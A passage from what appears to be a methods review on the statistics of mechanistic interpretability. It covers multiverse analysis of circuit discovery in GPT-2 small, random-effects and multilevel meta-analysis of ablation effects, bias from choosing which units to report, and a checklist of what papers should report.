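A researcher can run many protocols and report how much the conclusion varies, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this method to circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file the same explanation.

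Before the main run, Mahale registered a plan to combine seven search objectives, seven ways to ablate, four ways to alter the prompts, four scores, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. Two of the ablation methods do not use altered prompts, which reduced the number of combinations to 18,480. One search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. The threshold rule found no acceptable circuit for 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result.

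A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. If n_c of N circuits lead to statement c, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Mahale calls this the flip rate, and it was 73.2%. The most common statement, made for 41.1% of circuits, was that the behaviour is located in many components in early layers. The next most common, made for 28.5%, was that it is located in a few components in late layers.

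Agreeing on the score would have reduced the flip rate to 59.4%. No other single choice would have reduced it by more than about 3 percentage points, and the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate was 27.1%. Random circuits had a rate of 38.2% under the same conditions, so the search does better than chance, but analysts would still disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time.

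Which choice matters most depends on the outcome. The combination of ablation method and altered prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and the score for only 0.7%. Standardising the ablation would therefore help analysts find circuits of similar size, but it would have lowered the flip rate by only 3 points.

The 73.2% is probably pessimistic. It counts every combination equally, although analysts use some more often than others, and it includes both circuits of 10 edges and circuits of 10,000. One score had only 0.3% of its combinations discarded, while the other three had between 63% and 78% discarded, so a single score produced over half of the surviving circuits. The 27.1% is less affected by the differences in circuit size, but no less affected by the uneven weights.

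Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found theirs to be. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected from their accuracies alone (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits do not share one mechanism. But the smallest circuits answered only about 51% of prompts correctly. If that is close to guessing between two names, their answers would be unrelated whatever the mechanism, and the low agreement partly reflects circuits that do not work. Larger circuits also had kappas below 0.05, which is stronger evidence for Mahale's conclusion.

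The study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't report the effect of any single head or neuron. Its design is easier to apply to a single unit, because each combination gives a number that no program has to translate into a statement. Four replacement values, three sets of prompts and two choices of position give 24 effects for a head. A paper could report their range and how many exceed the effects of control heads under the same settings. It should not calculate a p-value by treating the 24 as independent samples, since the researcher chose the combinations and the effects all come from the same model. Mahale avoided doing this for the same reason.

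### Random-effects meta-analysis

Meta-analysis combines published effects into one estimate. In a random-effects model, each study i has its own true effect, and its published effect y_i is

y_i = θ + u_i + e_i

Here θ is the average true effect, u_i is how far study i's true effect lies from it, and e_i is sampling error. The variance of u_i is the between-study variance, τ². The sampling variance, s_i², is the square of the study's standard error. The pooled estimate gives more weight to precise studies:

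w_i = 1 / (s_i² + τ²)

pooled effect = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

standard error = 1 / √(Σ w_i)

One common way to estimate τ² starts with the weights that would apply if it were zero, a_i = 1/s_i². Let ȳ be the average of the effects with these weights, and let Q = Σ a_i (y_i − ȳ)². With k studies,

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ a_i − Σ a_i² / Σ a_i)

or zero if this is negative. Q would be about k − 1 if sampling error were the only source of variation.

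Suppose three studies ablate the same head and report these falls in logit difference:

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Weight if τ² = 0 | Weight with estimated τ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 44% | 35% |

With the simple weights, the average is 0.244 and Q is 22.2, far above 2. The formula gives τ² = 20.2/533 = 0.038, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The pooled effect is 0.32, with a standard error of 0.12 and an approximate 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.55. Without τ², the interval would be 0.18 to 0.31, which is too narrow because the calculation would treat all three studies as measuring the same effect.

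The interval of 0.09 to 0.55 is for the average effect. The true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, and that range is too narrow because three studies give a very rough estimate of τ².

Researchers in medicine often cannot say why effects differ between trials, but in ablation studies the likely causes are in the methods section. If study 1 used zero ablation and the others used mean ablation, the pooled 0.32 averages two different quantities, and its value depends on how many papers used each method. Estimating a separate effect for each replacement value, or adding the replacement value to the statistical model as a predictor, would be more informative. Neither is practical with three studies, which is a reason to remeasure the effects instead.

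A brief search found no published meta-analysis that pools the effects of ablating single neurons or heads, but the search was too small to rule one out.

### Why the usual standard errors are too small

The formulas above assume that the studies are independent. Entering every ablated unit as a separate study would break this assumption, because units in one model share the same training run and usually the same prompts.

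Suppose the effects of comparable heads vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.2 and within a model with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of twelve heads from one model then estimates the average across models with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.1²/12), or 0.20. Treating the heads as independent understates this as √((0.2² + 0.1²)/12), or 0.06. Adding more heads from the same model barely reduces the true standard error. Similarly, ten papers on GPT-2 small provide evidence about only one trained model.

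Prompts have the same problem. If 1,000 prompts come from ten templates of 100 each, and differences between templates account for a share ρ of the variance in the effect, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.3, this factor is about 31, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information about new templates as 33 independent ones. Noël points out that psycholinguists faced this issue after Clark described it in 1973. They had analyzed experiments as if the words used were the only words of interest, and later moved to statistical models that treat both people and words as samples.

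A multilevel model does this for ablation effects. For model i, unit j and template k, one version is

y_ijk = θ + m_i + u_ij + t_k + e_ijk

where m_i, u_ij and t_k are the deviations due to the model, the unit within it and the template, each with its own variance. With enough data, one can add a term for units that matter more on some templates than on others, and predictors such as the replacement value. The standard error of θ then depends mainly on the number of models and templates, as it should. With only two or three models, the variance of m_i is barely measurable, and no statistical technique can fix that.

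The estimated variances depend on which units the data include. Noël found that 18.4% of the variance over all the latents he measured in Gemma-2-2B came from latents having larger effects in some dictionaries than in others. Among the latents he could measure at the same tokens in every dictionary, the figure was 7.6%, even before he changed the tokens.

### Selected units

Most papers report the units with the largest effects, which makes a pooled estimate too high. Suppose a paper tests 144 heads whose true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 0.07, and the largest of the 144 will be about 0.19. Half of the variance is error, so the expected true effect of that head is half as large, about 0.09.

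If ten teams do this in ten models and publish their top heads, the pooled effect will be about 0.19 with a small standard error. More studies will make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.09.

Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts removes this bias. Huang's result is unusual because it is almost ready for a meta-analysis. The 0.412 nats was measured on held-out examples, and its 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474 implies a standard error of about 0.03. That interval was computed by resampling examples of one task in one model, so it does not include variation between tasks or models. Held-out prompts from the same templates also cannot correct for selecting heads that matter only in those templates.

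If a paper publishes the effects of all its units, a multilevel model can correct for selection without new data. It pulls each unit's estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the measurement is. In the example above, it would reduce 0.19 to 0.09.

This correction usually assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, but real effects may be much more uneven. In nine of Google's dictionaries, Noël found that the top 5% of latents accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect. In one of his comparisons, removing one of 240 latents changed a ratio of variances from 42 to 7. A normal model would pull such an extreme latent too far towards the average. Correcting with held-out data doesn't require this assumption, so it is safer where both corrections are available. Noël also recommends removing the largest latents one by one and showing how the result changes.

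### What papers report at present

Noël examined five papers that set a single SAE latent to zero and report the size of the change. He concludes that none of them states the token position of the measurement, although his table lists one as using a single hand-picked token. None clearly reports dividing the effect by the size of the perturbation. Noël stresses that he surveyed only what the papers state, and that their authors may have taken precautions they didn't describe. An earlier draft of his own paper also omitted the token position.

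He recommends that authors do four things:

- Report the position and how many positions they measured for each latent.
- Report the effect per unit of perturbation.
- Exclude special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, before averaging. Including that position changed the share of variance that one dictionary explained from 0.863 to −3.5.
- Report the range of results across reasonable ways to train the dictionary. In his own data, the ratio of a trained dictionary's typical effect to a baseline's varied from 1.007 to 2.297 across eight comparisons.

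The advice on positions and special tokens applies directly to neurons and heads. Neurons don't require training a dictionary, so the counterpart of the last item is a range over prompts and replacement values. It is best to report the effect per unit of perturbation alongside the raw effect.

Even a written description of a method may not be enough to reproduce its results. Noël reimplemented one of the five papers' methods for finding a certain kind of latent from its published specification, but found such latents only 0.41 to 0.44 times as often as the paper did. He could not explain the difference. In a broader audit of ten interpretability papers, Lin and Liu found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims require. They selected the papers deliberately, so the result may not be typical of the field.

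Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field needs a system for checking claims after publication. Their main example concerns small networks trained on an operation from group theory, not language models. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and a third later found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because of the methods used.

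They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of particular claims. Guidelines would come from those discussions, and software would trace each claim to its evidence. They call this material "meta-analysis" but do not mean statistical pooling. Their precedent is MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists the minimum information a biologist must report about a microarray experiment.

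Lan and colleagues have not tested the platform, and they admit that it depends on researchers choosing to take part. For ablation effects, its most useful feature would probably be a permanent place for null results, because leaving out unpublished effects can bias a pooled estimate. *The Story is Not the Science* describes a more automated approach, in which AI agents check a paper's code and data along with its text. Agents that read the code might have caught the error Huang found, which rerunning the program could not reveal.

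The table lists what a paper has to report for others to compare its effects, with a result that shows why each item matters.

| What to report | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The unit, and the exact point in the code where the ablation happens | Ablating heads one step too late gave effects with a correlation of 0.057 to the correct ones (Huang) |
| The prompts, and the intact score on them | One extra sentence lowered the intact logit difference from 3.56 to 1.23 (Wang and colleagues) |
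| The token positions | Using common tokens cut the apparent disagreement between dictionaries from 7.6% of the variance to about zero (Noël) |
| The replacement value and its reference set | Zeroing twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while their means over similar questions had no effect (Yavuz) |
| What the model recalculates after the ablation | One head's figure for successorship was 27% by total effect and 6.5% by indirect effect (*Successor Heads*) |
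| The logits or probabilities for each input | Accuracy on arithmetic was already 0.0%, so it could not register any damage (Huang) |
| How the authors chose the units, and the effect on held-out prompts | Lesions chosen for their effect on one prompt produced the intended type of aphasia in 1 of 184 other answers (*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*) |
| The effects of many control units | Three of the 32 heads in one layer did more damage than the head of interest (*Borrowed Geometry*) |
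| Code and software versions | Two copies of one notebook gave rises in loss of 1.454 and 0.118 (TransformerLens) |
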